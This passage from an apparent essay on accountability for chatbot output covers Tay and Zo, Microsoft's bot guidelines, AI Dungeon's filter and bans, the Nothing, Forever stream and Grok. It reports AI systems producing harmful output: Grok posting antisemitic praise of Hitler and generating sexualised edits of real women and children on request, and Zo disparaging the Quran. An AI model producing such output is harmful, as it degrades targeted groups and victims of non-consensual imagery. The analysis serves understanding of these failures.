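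The paper's distinction between learning software and other software is weak. Two Headlines didn't learn anything, and its output still surprised Kazemi every couple of weeks. The conclusion that unpredictable software is "dangerous by design" would cover his bot too, although the worst it could do was post a cruel joke to people who had chosen to follow it. The paper also assumes that a program like Tay is too opaque for its developers to trace an error. Hammond thought Tay was only reassembling strings, in which case tracing a tweet could have been fairly simple. Outsiders couldn't tell which was true without Microsoft's help.

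*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) attributes Tay's collapse to its users and the program together, and calls this "symbiotic agency". That seems correct as an account of causes, but it doesn't reduce Microsoft's responsibility, because Microsoft designed the program so that users could shape its output.

### Zo, the chatbot that changed the subject

In December 2016 Microsoft began testing another chatbot, Zo, on the messaging app Kik (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot*). Microsoft later added Facebook Messenger, Skype and other services. BuzzFeed News reported that Zo was built on the same technology as Tay, though Microsoft called it more evolved. The main difference for users was that Microsoft had programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion.

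Zo did not always avoid sensitive topics. In 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter typed "Sarah palin", and Zo declined to discuss politics. Neowin reprints Zo's answer when the reporter then asked what it thought about healthcare: "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent." This was Zo's fourth message. The question contained no religious word for a filter to catch, and a filter that checked Zo's replies for "Quran" would have missed the misspelling.

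Microsoft said that such replies were rare, that it had taken action, and that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. So a bot of this kind could insult a religion without any attackers, which makes "a coordinated attack" look like only part of the explanation for Tay. According to BuzzFeed News, Microsoft said it objected to the replies because they wouldn't encourage people to keep chatting, which is an odd reason to object to a bot telling a user that the Quran is violent.

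When the avoidance did work, it caused offence of another kind. A Quartz writer who talked to Zo for more than a year compared pairs of similar messages:

| Message to Zo | Kind of reply |
|---|---|
| "I get bullied sometimes" | Sympathy, and a question about what happened |
| The same, "for being Muslim" | A refusal to talk about religion or politics |
| A plan to meet at church on Sunday | Friendly small talk |
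| A song that "played at my bar mitzvah" | A put-down |

If the user persisted, Zo ended the conversation. Kazemi's word list had the same problem with Pakistan. A bullied Muslim teenager would find that Zo would not discuss the subject, while a Christian could talk about church.

A Microsoft spokesperson told Quartz that "we design the AI to have agency to make choices" and that Zo guided users towards topics it could handle better. The company would not comment on the bar mitzvah. But when the word "Muslim" automatically triggers a reply, the AI is hardly making a choice. Microsoft had chosen the rule behind the reply, or at least the method that produced the rule. After Quartz contacted the company, Zo reacted a little less harshly to "Jews" and "Arabs".

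### Ten guidelines for other people's bots

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Quartz in September 2016 that the first thing he had to do was lay out principles for the company's own developers. In November 2018 Microsoft published ten guidelines for anyone building a chatbot. Lili Cheng, the vice president who announced them, wrote that they drew on lessons from products such as Zo and the voice assistant Cortana, but she didn't mention Tay.

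Packt Hub, a site for programmers, lists all ten. Several have little to do with what went wrong in 2016.

| Guideline, in short | Would it have helped with Tay? |
|---|---|
| 1. State the bot's purpose, and take special care with consequential uses | Not much; Cheng's examples of consequential uses are jobs, money and health |
| 2. Tell people that it is a bot | No; Tay's account already did |
| 3. Hand over to a person when the bot can't cope | Only if enough people had been on duty |
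| 4. Respect cultural norms and guard against misuse | Yes |
| 5. Make the bot reliable | Partly, through monitoring and better records |
| 6. Treat people fairly | It covers the harm but not the attack |
| 7–9. Protect privacy, secure data, make the bot accessible | No |
| 10. Accept responsibility | Only afterwards |

The fourth guideline is the one that fits Tay. Microsoft's *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, part of a free course for developers, recommends filters on both what users type and what the bot says, a way to report abuse, and human moderators. It describes open-ended conversation as high-risk and in need of "substantial monitoring". It also warns that "any system that can be exploited will be exploited". That is much closer to the view of Miller and colleagues than to Lee's apology. If every weakness will attract an attacker, a company can't say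 much in its defence by pointing out that it missed a specific one. (The warning evidently didn't reach everyone, since Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the same platform in 2025.)

Some of the advice would have caused new problems. The course advises developers to keep away from controversial topics, including race, "as entirely as possible". Zo did roughly this to its Muslim and Jewish users. A developer who follows this advice, which is part of the fourth guideline, may well break the sixth, on fairness. The course also suggests that a bot should learn from users' reports of abuse. Unless somebody checked the reports first, the people who had organised to corrupt Tay could mislead the bot by filing false ones. None of the ten titles mentions limiting what a bot learns from strangers, starting with volunteers or keeping the volume low enough to supervise.

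Microsoft's fifth guideline, *Ensure your bot is reliable*, advises developers to build in traceability, meaning records that let them investigate an error, because something "will go wrong". With such records for Tay, Microsoft could have said which tweets users had dictated and where the others came from, an explanation that Lee left out.

The tenth guideline is "Accept responsibility". Microsoft's *Summary and resources*, which closes the course, restates it as "You are responsible for your bot's actions". This is broader than the responsibility Lee accepted, which was for failing to foresee an attack, because it covers whatever the bot does, foreseen or not. By this standard, Microsoft would have been responsible for the tweet about Taylor Swift even if nobody could have predicted it.

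The reason given for the guideline is less solid. Dynamics Consultants' *Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, a software firm's paraphrase, says developers are responsible because bots are many years away from acting autonomously and accepting responsibility for themselves. This could suggest that developers will become less responsible as bots improve, even though a more autonomous bot would still have a maker and an operator. Cheng gave a better reason when she told companies to think of a bot as an "extension of your brand". A company can't easily disown something that speaks to the public in its name, although Lee had tried to when he wrote that Tay's tweets did not represent "who we are".

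Concern for a company's brand mostly protects its customers. Microsoft's *Responsible bots*, the page that introduces the guidelines, says they are meant to help build trust in the company a bot represents and that they are not legal advice. Someone a bot insults may never have been a customer. The short form of the tenth guideline doesn't specify whether the company owes that person an apology, an explanation or money.

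Packt Hub reports that more than 360,000 developers were using Microsoft's Bot Framework, its tools for building chatbots. When Microsoft told these developers that they were responsible for their bots, it was speaking mainly as their supplier, and the sentence doesn't cover what Microsoft might owe if its own tools failed. The following year, Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* described how the company's marketing team had applied the guidelines to an assistant that emails potential customers. It illustrated three of the ten guidelines, those on purpose, handing over to a person, and reliability, but gave no example of accepting responsibility.

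## A game and a show built on another firm's language model, 2021–2023

Two small companies built entertainment products on GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI trained and rented out over the internet. Latitude used it to run AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and Mismatch Media used it to write Nothing, Forever, a sitcom meant to run endlessly. Both companies faced the practical question of what a supplier owes the makers who build on its product, since neither could retrain the model from scratch and OpenAI could end either company's access to it.

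### A story with three sources

In AI Dungeon, a player types what a character does, the model writes what happens next, and the story continues for as long as the player likes. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told Utah Business that a player might give a dragon a pastry and end up opening a bakery with the dragon. The game came out in late 2019 and had more than a million players within two months.

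In 2020 Latitude added a version of AI Dungeon that ran on GPT-3. It wrote in the announcement that it had worked with OpenAI for several weeks and fine-tuned the model on AI Dungeon data. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller collection of text, so that its output is more like that text. Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), gave the fine-tuning as one reason not to judge GPT-3 in general by the game.

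Three bodies of text shaped each new sentence: the text OpenAI had trained the model on, the text Latitude had fine-tuned it on, and the story so far, which the player had partly written. A reporter for Utah Business turned off the game's safe mode, played a princess rescuing her kingdom, and soon got an extremely graphic scene. Walton said that Latitude hadn't expected so much pornography. He explained that developers of an ordinary game program each thing that can happen, while with AI they start "with everything possible" and have to add limits.

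### OpenAI's demand and Latitude's filter

In early 2021 some players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude writes in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed the stories and took the matter to OpenAI, but Utah Business reported that OpenAI learned of them and brought its concerns to Latitude. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an easy content decision and said, "This is not the future for AI that any of us want."

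By Latitude's account, OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such material, and Latitude agreed with the change. But OpenAI gave Latitude a choice between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked adult sex and fantasy violence. Latitude feared that OpenAI would shut the game down, so it rushed to release its own filter.

The filter went live on 26 April 2021 without any announcement. It wrongly reacted to a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. One player told Vice that it stopped a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and wouldn't let a character who was a mother hug her children goodbye (*Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*). It also missed text it should have caught.

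A filter for something rare will produce many false alarms even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose one passage in 1,000 breaks the rule, and the filter catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million passages it flags 900 that break the rule and 9,990 that don't, so about one flag in twelve is correct. Kazemi was willing to accept nearly the same ratio for Two Headlines, where a false alarm meant losing a joke. In AI Dungeon, a false alarm could get a player banned, because the first version of the system issued bans automatically.

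Latitude also had staff read flagged stories, including private ones. It told players that a reader would stop if the flag was a mistake, but might look through the player's other stories if it wasn't. Walton said this happened in "very few cases", which didn't reassure people who had written things they would never show anyone. A security researcher who got into the game's data estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit. One player, a survivor of childhood abuse who used the game to work through it, compared the news to learning that "there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

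Latitude had limited options. Its filter was unreliable, so someone had to check any bans based on it, which meant reading players' stories. Latitude says that OpenAI's terms required these manual checks. But the problem arose because Latitude punished players at all. A filter that only refused to continue a story would merely annoy them, even if it were wrong eleven times in twelve.

### Players banned for what the model wrote

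Some players lost their accounts over passages they hadn't written, and Latitude later concluded that many of the players "weren't even at fault". Community members had found unsafe material in Latitude's fine-tuning data. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but the game kept producing unsafe passages. Latitude says it then found that OpenAI's base model had also been trained on unsafe data.

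Latitude gave this account in 2023, after it had changed suppliers, and the account shifts some of the blame to OpenAI. But Latitude's admission about the fine-tuning text goes against its own interest, which makes that part easier to believe. Utah Business also found that most of the game's sexual detail came from the model, though it was referring to pornography in general. This evidence doesn't show what share of the prohibited passages began with the model, and some players clearly did ask for them.

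Players could be blamed for text the model wrote, because the filter checked the whole story and the ban applied to the player. A player who deliberately steers a story towards abuse deserves the ban, but one who types an innocent line and gets an abusive one back is closer to a victim of the product. Latitude could presumably have told the two apart, since the game received the player's words separately from the model's. Tracking who wrote each line would have cleared the second player, but it would not have settled cases where someone writes a suggestive line and the model goes much further.

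Latitude's share of the responsibility resembles Fowler's, because it put a body of text into a program without checking it properly. Latitude says it should have screened the data better. It could also have sampled the base model's output for problems, but only OpenAI could examine or change that model's training data. The players controlled neither Latitude's data nor the base model, but they lost their accounts.

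Players suffered from a second decision that they couldn't have known about. In May 2021 somebody posted about 100 extracts from their stories on 4chan. According to AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, OpenAI traced the extracts to a subcontractor's worker, who labelled text to improve OpenAI's detection of sexual content involving children. Latitude says it neither knew that OpenAI had passed on the stories nor gave permission. Latitude then took too long to tell its players, which it blames on its lawyers' advice and a requirement that OpenAI approve its announcements. That requirement is hard to defend, because it meant that Latitude couldn't explain the leak without permission from a company involved in it.

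Latitude stopped the manual moderation in August 2021. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* describes the current system, which applies limits to the model. The model generates several possible replies so that the game can deliver one that passes the filter. Hitting a limit has no consequences for the player, and nobody reads private stories. Published stories still have to follow community rules, which is reasonable because players choose to publish them.

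### The night Larry Feinberg was left without a filter

*Nothing, Forever* began streaming on Twitch, a live video site, in December 2022. It imitated the sitcom *Seinfeld*, with blocky animated characters, a laugh track and dialogue from Davinci, the most capable version of GPT-3. On 5 February 2023 the main character, Larry Feinberg, stood in a comedy club and considered doing a routine claiming that being transgender is a mental illness. Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days.

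Skyler Hartle, one of the show's creators, told Kotaku that Davinci had started failing and the show was cycling through empty rooms. To avoid downtime, Mismatch switched to Curie, a less capable model that Hartle called Davinci's predecessor. Hartle at first said that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but failed with Curie. Gizmodo's *Twitch Kicks AI-Generated Seinfeld Show Off Air After Not-Jerry Makes Transphobic Remark* reported that by later on Monday morning the makers had found they had never connected the moderation tool.

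So the show had been running without that filter since it started. Mismatch apparently took weeks of harmless nonsense as proof that the tool was working, when Davinci's output had been harmless without it. The switch to Curie probably made things worse, since the remarks came the same night, though one incident is weak evidence about a model.

| Step | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Mismatch launches the show without the moderation tool | Mismatch, by feeding the program a sentence that any filter should reject and seeing if it aired; OpenAI, if it had still been reviewing new applications |
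| Davinci fails | OpenAI, if the fault lay in its service |
| Mismatch switches to Curie | Mismatch, by showing a rerun until Davinci worked again |
| Curie writes the monologue | OpenAI, in part, through training; Mismatch, in part, through its prompts |
| The program performs the monologue live | Mismatch, with a working filter or a person watching |
| The stream stays up | Mismatch or Twitch, but only after viewers had heard it |

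Mismatch appears in every row except the second, and it may belong there too. Hartle spoke of an outage but later said that Mismatch had found "the root cause of our issue", which suggests that the fault may have been Mismatch's own. The easiest remedy was in the first row and would have taken a minute.

OpenAI's moderation tool might not have caught the monologue, but it had a better chance than a blocklist because it assesses whole passages. A blocklist would almost certainly have missed it, because Larry used no slurs.

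Hartle's apology correctly put the company's error before the technical fault. In a statement quoted in The Forward's *‘Cancel culture’ comes for the AI ‘Seinfeld’* (2023), he called it "a mistake on our side that resulted in a technical issue". Fowler and Microsoft had both started with the program or its attackers. Hartle also said the remarks didn't reflect the company's values, though nobody had really thought they did. Mismatch needed a second announcement to get the facts right, but it issued that correction within hours, even though the correction made the company look worse.

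In *The AI-powered Seinfeld spoof is set to return to Twitch*, Peters asked Hartle how Mismatch would know that its repairs worked. Hartle said Mismatch had connected the tool and was testing for bad text that got through, but that generative AI has "an inherent uncertainty". He also planned a second check, in which an OpenAI language model would answer questions about each piece of text. That would probably catch more, but OpenAI would then supply both the model that generated the text and the two checks on it. An outage could disable all three, so the show would need to go silent whenever a check failed to respond. On the night of the monologue, Mismatch had instead prioritized staying on air.

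The show returned in March, according to Gizmodo's *AI Seinfeld Show ‘Nothing, Forever’ Gets Un-Cancelled*, so Mismatch had kept it off the air longer than Twitch required.

### What OpenAI asked of developers then

Between the two cases, OpenAI changed how it supervised its customers. In the early days of GPT-3, a developer needed OpenAI's approval before serving the model's output to more than five people. Packt's *Going live*, from a handbook for GPT-3 developers, warned that OpenAI could immediately revoke the access of anyone who did so without approval. In the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer quotes a rule under which OpenAI sometimes approved programs that summarise text, if they took in no more than a paragraph and used its content filter.

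OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* quotes the notice, in which the company said it would monitor for violations instead and believed this would be "more effective at preventing misuse". Nothing, Forever launched that December.

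The earlier system might well have caught Mismatch's mistake, because reviewers ask questions such as whether the filter is on. It would have helped less with AI Dungeon, which OpenAI had helped Latitude to build. The game's problems developed over months from what players typed and what the models had learned, and monitoring is better suited to finding such problems.

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* had a rule that fitted the sitcom. OpenAI told anyone livestreaming GPT-3's output to "manually review each generation before sharing or while streaming", to attribute the content to their own name or company, and to share nothing that might offend others. For books and other written work, OpenAI added that "it is a human who must take ultimate responsibility". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), updated ten days after Larry's monologue, placed livestreams under the sharing policy.

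Having someone watch Nothing, Forever around the clock would have taken four or five full-time employees. Mismatch evidently had nobody ready to cut the sound, and OpenAI apparently let a famous stream run for weeks without enforcing its rule. When a supplier writes a strict rule and doesn't enforce it, the main effect is that someone else is in breach when things go wrong. Mismatch should still have followed the rule or told OpenAI that it couldn't.

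Another of OpenAI's rules was looser. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* reported in late 2021 that OpenAI prohibited projects that "knowingly" generated hateful or sexually explicit text, or knowingly let others do so. That wording doesn't cover unpredictable output, because Mismatch didn't know what Larry would say, and neither did a player whose innocent line got an abusive reply. The livestream rule works better for generative systems because it depends on what the maker did before publishing, regardless of what the maker knew.

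### What OpenAI asks now

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, don't mention livestreams. They require human review only for automated high-stakes actions, in areas such as medicine, housing, credit and employment. A developer needs approval to resell direct access to the models but doesn't need it just to build them into a product, so neither the game nor the sitcom would need approval for that reason.

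OpenAI's rules on children are strict and detailed. The company prohibits sexualising anyone under 18 and reports apparent abuse material to a national clearing house in the United States. Its rules on hateful speech are less clear. They forbid harassment and hate-based violence but don't list hateful remarks in general, and it isn't obvious that Larry's monologue would break them.

OpenAI now relies more on its contracts. In its *Service terms* (2026), the company promises to cover business customers if someone sues them because the model's output infringes a copyright or similar right. A customer loses that protection if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. This gives a company like Mismatch a financial reason to check that its filter is on. But the promise covers only intellectual property, so it would not protect a customer whose program insulted or defamed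 somebody.

The same terms make people who build customised versions of ChatGPT "solely responsible", as between them and OpenAI, for output based on their instructions and settings. Under that wording, Latitude would have been responsible for AI Dungeon passages that came from its own settings, but not obviously for those that came from OpenAI's training data. In practice it may be impossible to tell which is which. Because the clause applies only "as between" the two companies, it also can't settle what either of them owes to a player or viewer who never signed it.

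Some suppliers' rules apply to makers through a third company. Databricks' *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* requires customers who use OpenAI's models on its service to keep users of their chat applications to a set topic. A game built around letting players do whatever they like, such as befriending a dragon or opening a bakery, would have trouble complying.

### Who could do what

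| | OpenAI | Latitude and Mismatch | Twitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Model supplier | Makers and operators | Platform for the sitcom |
| Could change | The base model and the terms of access | Prompts, filters and choice of model; for Latitude, the fine-tuning text | Nothing in the program |
| Could stop | Any product using its service | Their own product, at once | The channel |
| Duties that follow | Screen training data, warn makers about known faults, enforce its own rules | Test filters, plan for outages, watch the output, tell users what went wrong | Remove what breaks its rules and say why |

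Twitch had the least control over what Larry said, and its response was the simplest. Its rules against attacking people for being transgender apply to whatever a channel broadcasts, and it suspended the channel without, as far as anyone knows, asking which model had written the words. According to Exclaim!, the makers appealed, apparently without success. PC Gamer's *That AI generated Seinfeld show has already been suspended from Twitch* noted that Twitch hadn't confirmed the reason for the suspension, so the public learned it from the makers.

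AI Dungeon had no such outside platform for its stories. Latitude ran the game, hosted the stories and enforced the rules, and only its supplier, OpenAI, could overrule it. OpenAI used that power for a good purpose, but set a deadline that made a bad filter likely. Its power also depended on makers having no alternative to its models. Within days of the new filter, more than 6,000 people had joined the chat server of NovelAI, a rival that planned to use an openly available model outside OpenAI's control.

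Latitude apologised for the whole affair and wrote that, although some of it had been outside its control, "we are accountable for choosing our tech partners". In 2021 it had little choice of partner, because OpenAI was its only supplier and hardly anyone else offered a comparable model. It has since changed its main supplier and rebuilt the game so that it no longer depends on any one company.

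## Grok on X: blaming a code change, then blaming users, 2025–2026

Larry Feinberg's monologue involved a separate model supplier, maker and platform, but one owner fills all these roles for the chatbot Grok, so there was no outside supplier or platform to blame. Elon Musk's company xAI built the model, wrote its system prompt and ran its account on X, formerly Twitter, which belongs to the same group. (xAI is now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence.) When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed a code change. When Grok undressed women and children in pictures that winter, X blamed the users who had requested the images.

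### Sixteen hours of old instructions

Anyone on X can mention @grok in a post and get a public reply. In early July 2025 Musk said that an update would "significantly" improve Grok's answers. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), some of the Nazi references were unprompted. xAI stopped the replies later that day.

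Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late that Friday, xAI apologised and said that an update to "an upstream code path" had brought back some old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. The update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and was live for 16 hours.

xAI found the lines responsible by ablation, which means removing parts of a system in turn to see which of them matter. One line told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The last asked it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

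Grok produced its replies by continuing a text that contained the company's instructions, the earlier posts in the thread and the user's question. If the earlier posts are hateful and Grok has been instructed to match their tone, a hateful reply becomes much more likely. That reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next one has more hateful text to match. xAI acknowledged that its instructions had made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread and ignore its "core values" to be engaging.

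xAI also said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. The sixteen hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at 3 p.m., so Grok apparently kept posting for at least three hours after xAI noticed them. xAI could have switched Grok off before running the tests.

xAI's explanation was much better than Microsoft's for Tay, because it quoted the instructions and published the new system prompt. But xAI didn't say who had made the change or why nobody had caught it in testing. The word "deprecated" also makes the instructions sound like debris, although somebody at the company had written them and presumably once wanted Grok to follow them.

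### The users, the prompt or the model

xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. Musk has complained about the model too. By The Decoder's account, he attributes Grok's habit of contradicting him to mainstream training data.

Musk said Grok was "too compliant" and xAI blamed a code change, and for most of the replies these explanations are compatible. The instructions told Grok to go along with the tone of the people it was answering, which made it compliant. But Musk's explanation omits that his own company had asked for this compliance, and it can't account for replies that nobody prompted. xAI's explanation might account for some of those, since Grok could have picked up the tone from other people's posts in the thread.

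The claim that the model was not at fault is harder to accept. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a chatbot could follow them by being rude about politicians. xAI's tests may show that the bad replies depended on those lines. To rule out the model as a contributing cause, xAI would also have had to show that other models behave just as badly when given the same lines in the same threads, and its statement describes no such test.

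Musk's complaint about training data is compatible with both of the other explanations, but it concerns a different problem, since he thought the model was too mainstream and the July posts were extreme. The complaint may help explain why anyone wrote an instruction about offending the politically correct. The Decoder traces the whole affair to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok, which is plausible but is a judgement about motive. It also reports that Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering on subjects such as abortion. xAI said it would correct this in the model itself, and so accepted that not all of Grok's unwanted behaviour came from the prompt.

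xAI called the July posts an isolated incident. In May 2025, however, Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. The word "unauthorized" moves the blame to an employee, and "upstream code path" moves it to a technical step. In both cases, a few sentences of instructions went live on a public account before anyone had properly checked their effect. xAI could have tried each new prompt on a few hundred old threads, including some nasty ones.

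The repaired prompt still included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were "well substantiated with empirical evidence". That condition is an improvement, but it depends on how Grok classifies evidence, and racists on the internet usually cite statistics.

### "Put her in a bikini"

The second scandal followed the release of new features rather than a faulty update. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on its own website in August 2025. In December it gave all users tools for generating and editing images, according to a lawsuit described in Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (2026). A user on X could now reply to a stranger's photo with "@Grok, put her in a bikini", and Grok would post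 the altered picture publicly.

AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests and 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January, without searching for any particular content. It found that 95 per cent of mentions of @Grok were replies to other people's posts and that 83 per cent of the people making requests appeared to be men. Simple requests worked, so users didn't have to trick Grok.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
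|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing, 81% of them women | 53% | None |
| The New York Times (2026) | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | About 3 million |

The Independent reports that the Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in those 11 days. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and the Center scaled this number up. With a sample this large, sampling error is unlikely to exceed one percentage point, and the definitions matter more. The New York Times counted only images of women and described its estimate as conservative.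 Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* says the Center did not look at the prompts or the original photos or determine whether anyone had consented. Its method would therefore count pictures like the one Musk made of himself in a bikini on 1 January, which Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) mentions.

The number of sexualised images of children is less certain. The Center's estimate of 23,338 must come from about 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Fortune (2026) reports that AI Forensics found 30 images of young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Scaling up 30 in 20,000 the same way gives about 7,000.

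Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is the middle of a range and the Center judged how the pictures looked, not whether they were illegal. But even 7,000 images in 11 days would be one every two or three minutes.

### What X said and what it switched off

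On 28 December the Grok account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. AI Forensics puts "apology" in quotation marks, which seems right because a chatbot can write an apology as easily as any other text but can't repair its own safeguards. When journalists asked xAI for comment, they got the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies".

Musk responded on 3 January that people who had Grok produce illegal material would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety account repeated the warning and said that X removes illegal material, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* pointed out that the account didn't apologise for what the tool could do. X's new terms of service, in force from 15 January, also made users responsible for the AI content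 they create.

The restrictions came in this order:

1. On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers.
2. On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing photos of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", for paying users too. In the same statement, quoted by DW, it said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal.

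SpaceX Super Intelligence now says that it acted promptly. The paywall came 12 days after the Grok account's apology, and the technical measures came 17 days after it. The paywall made it easier to identify people who made illegal requests, since they had to pay. But the tool still worked for people who paid, and Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable". AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

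By 13–14 January, the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. The paywall may have caused some of the fall by changing who was requesting images. The rest suggests that X could have prevented most of these images from the start.

The measures left gaps. Matthews (2026) reports that staff at The Verge could still use Grok to undress people in pictures the day after the announcement. X also hadn't mentioned the separate Grok website, where a researcher from AI Forensics uploaded a photo and got back a version showing the person in a bikini. Nine months later, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented. The article didn't identify who had tested this.

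X was also slow to remove what Grok had posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still available on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone could still open the image at its direct URL. On 14 January, according to Lawfare, Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images. Researchers had already reported images of children in bikinis and transparent clothes, which his denial did not cover.

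### The case for holding users responsible

The users deserve a great deal of blame. In most of the earlier cases nobody chose the output, but here a man picked a woman, decided what to do to her picture and got roughly what he asked for, so he can't say he was surprised. AI Dungeon's players had a much better excuse, because some of them lost their accounts over passages the model had introduced.

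Some of these requests are also crimes. British law already prohibited possessing sexual images of children and sharing intimate images of adults without their consent, including images made with AI. According to Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, creating or requesting an intimate image without consent has also been a crime since 6 February 2026. The offence of requesting fits Grok's users well because they often contribute only a request.

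Musk's comparison with uploading is fair to users. Someone who makes an illegal picture with Grok shouldn't get more lenient treatment than someone who makes it in a photo editor and uploads it. Some users also worked hard to get around Grok's limits. Virginia says in its lawsuit that people openly traded prompts for this, although it mentions this to criticise the companies for reacting slowly.

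The company has kept to this position. In its November 2026 statement, which Rankin quotes, it blamed "bad actors" who had found ways to misuse the image tool and called for their prosecution "to the fullest extent of the law".

### Why the users' guilt doesn't clear the company

The comparison with uploading doesn't work for X because the company only hosts the pictures users upload, but its program makes the ones they request from Grok and its account publishes them. AI Forensics says EU law normally shields platforms from liability for what users post, on the assumption that harmful content comes from users and the platform's job is to remove it once notified. Here the platform's owner also produced the content. Lawyers told Axios, for *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026), that Grok also bears liability because it generates the images, though strictly the liability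 would fall on the company.

xAI could easily have foreseen the problem. It couldn't know which photo someone would choose next, but it offered the public a free tool that edits strangers' photos on request, and some people were bound to use it to undress those strangers. AI Forensics also argues that the problem was foreseeable, because users needed no tricks, and adds that the system "worked as intended". That last claim is uncertain, because xAI may have intended only a general photo editor. By the end of December, the company could see the problem on its own website.

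According to Virginia's lawsuit, Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words like "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is underage. No court has ruled on this yet. If Virginia has quoted the prompt fairly, the people who wrote it considered requests for sexual content about girls in advance and told the program to give the user the benefit of the doubt.

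X's warning to users also does not address pictures that are cruel but legal, because it covered only illegal content. Its country-by-country block has the same limit. A fake picture of an adult woman in a bikini is lawful in many places. AI Forensics also mentions images edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, which laws about "sexually explicit" material would probably miss. If only users who break the law are responsible, no one is responsible for these pictures.

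Even for the illegal pictures, prosecution would be slow. The Center estimates that Grok produced 23,338 images of children in 11 days. If each took an investigator ten hours, they would occupy about 130 people for a year. Some users surely made many images each, which would reduce the work, but others will be in countries whose police aren't interested. Prosecution also comes after the picture has appeared under the victim's own post, which a refusal by the program would have prevented.

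The company seems to have spent very little on prevention. Vergnolle cites internal documents which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate puts Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year, or 28 to 42 million for each safety worker.

The terms of service don't change this. AI Forensics notes that xAI's terms say users "own and are responsible for" what Grok produces, while the company claims broad rights to their data. Such terms may settle matters between the company and the user, but the woman in the picture never agreed that only the user would answer to her. (Nor would California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, prevent a company from blaming its users.)

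### Investigations and lawsuits by December 2026

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok by 12 January. None of the larger investigations had led to a published decision on the images by early December 2026.

| Authority | First formal step in 2026 | Main question | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Investigation, 12 January | Did X assess and limit the risk of illegal content? | Open, with no provisional decision |
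| California's attorney general | Investigation, 14 January | Did xAI break state law by making the images or helping others to make them? | No outcome announced |
| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? | Open |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, 23 November | Did Musk's companies break consumer protection law? | Just begun |

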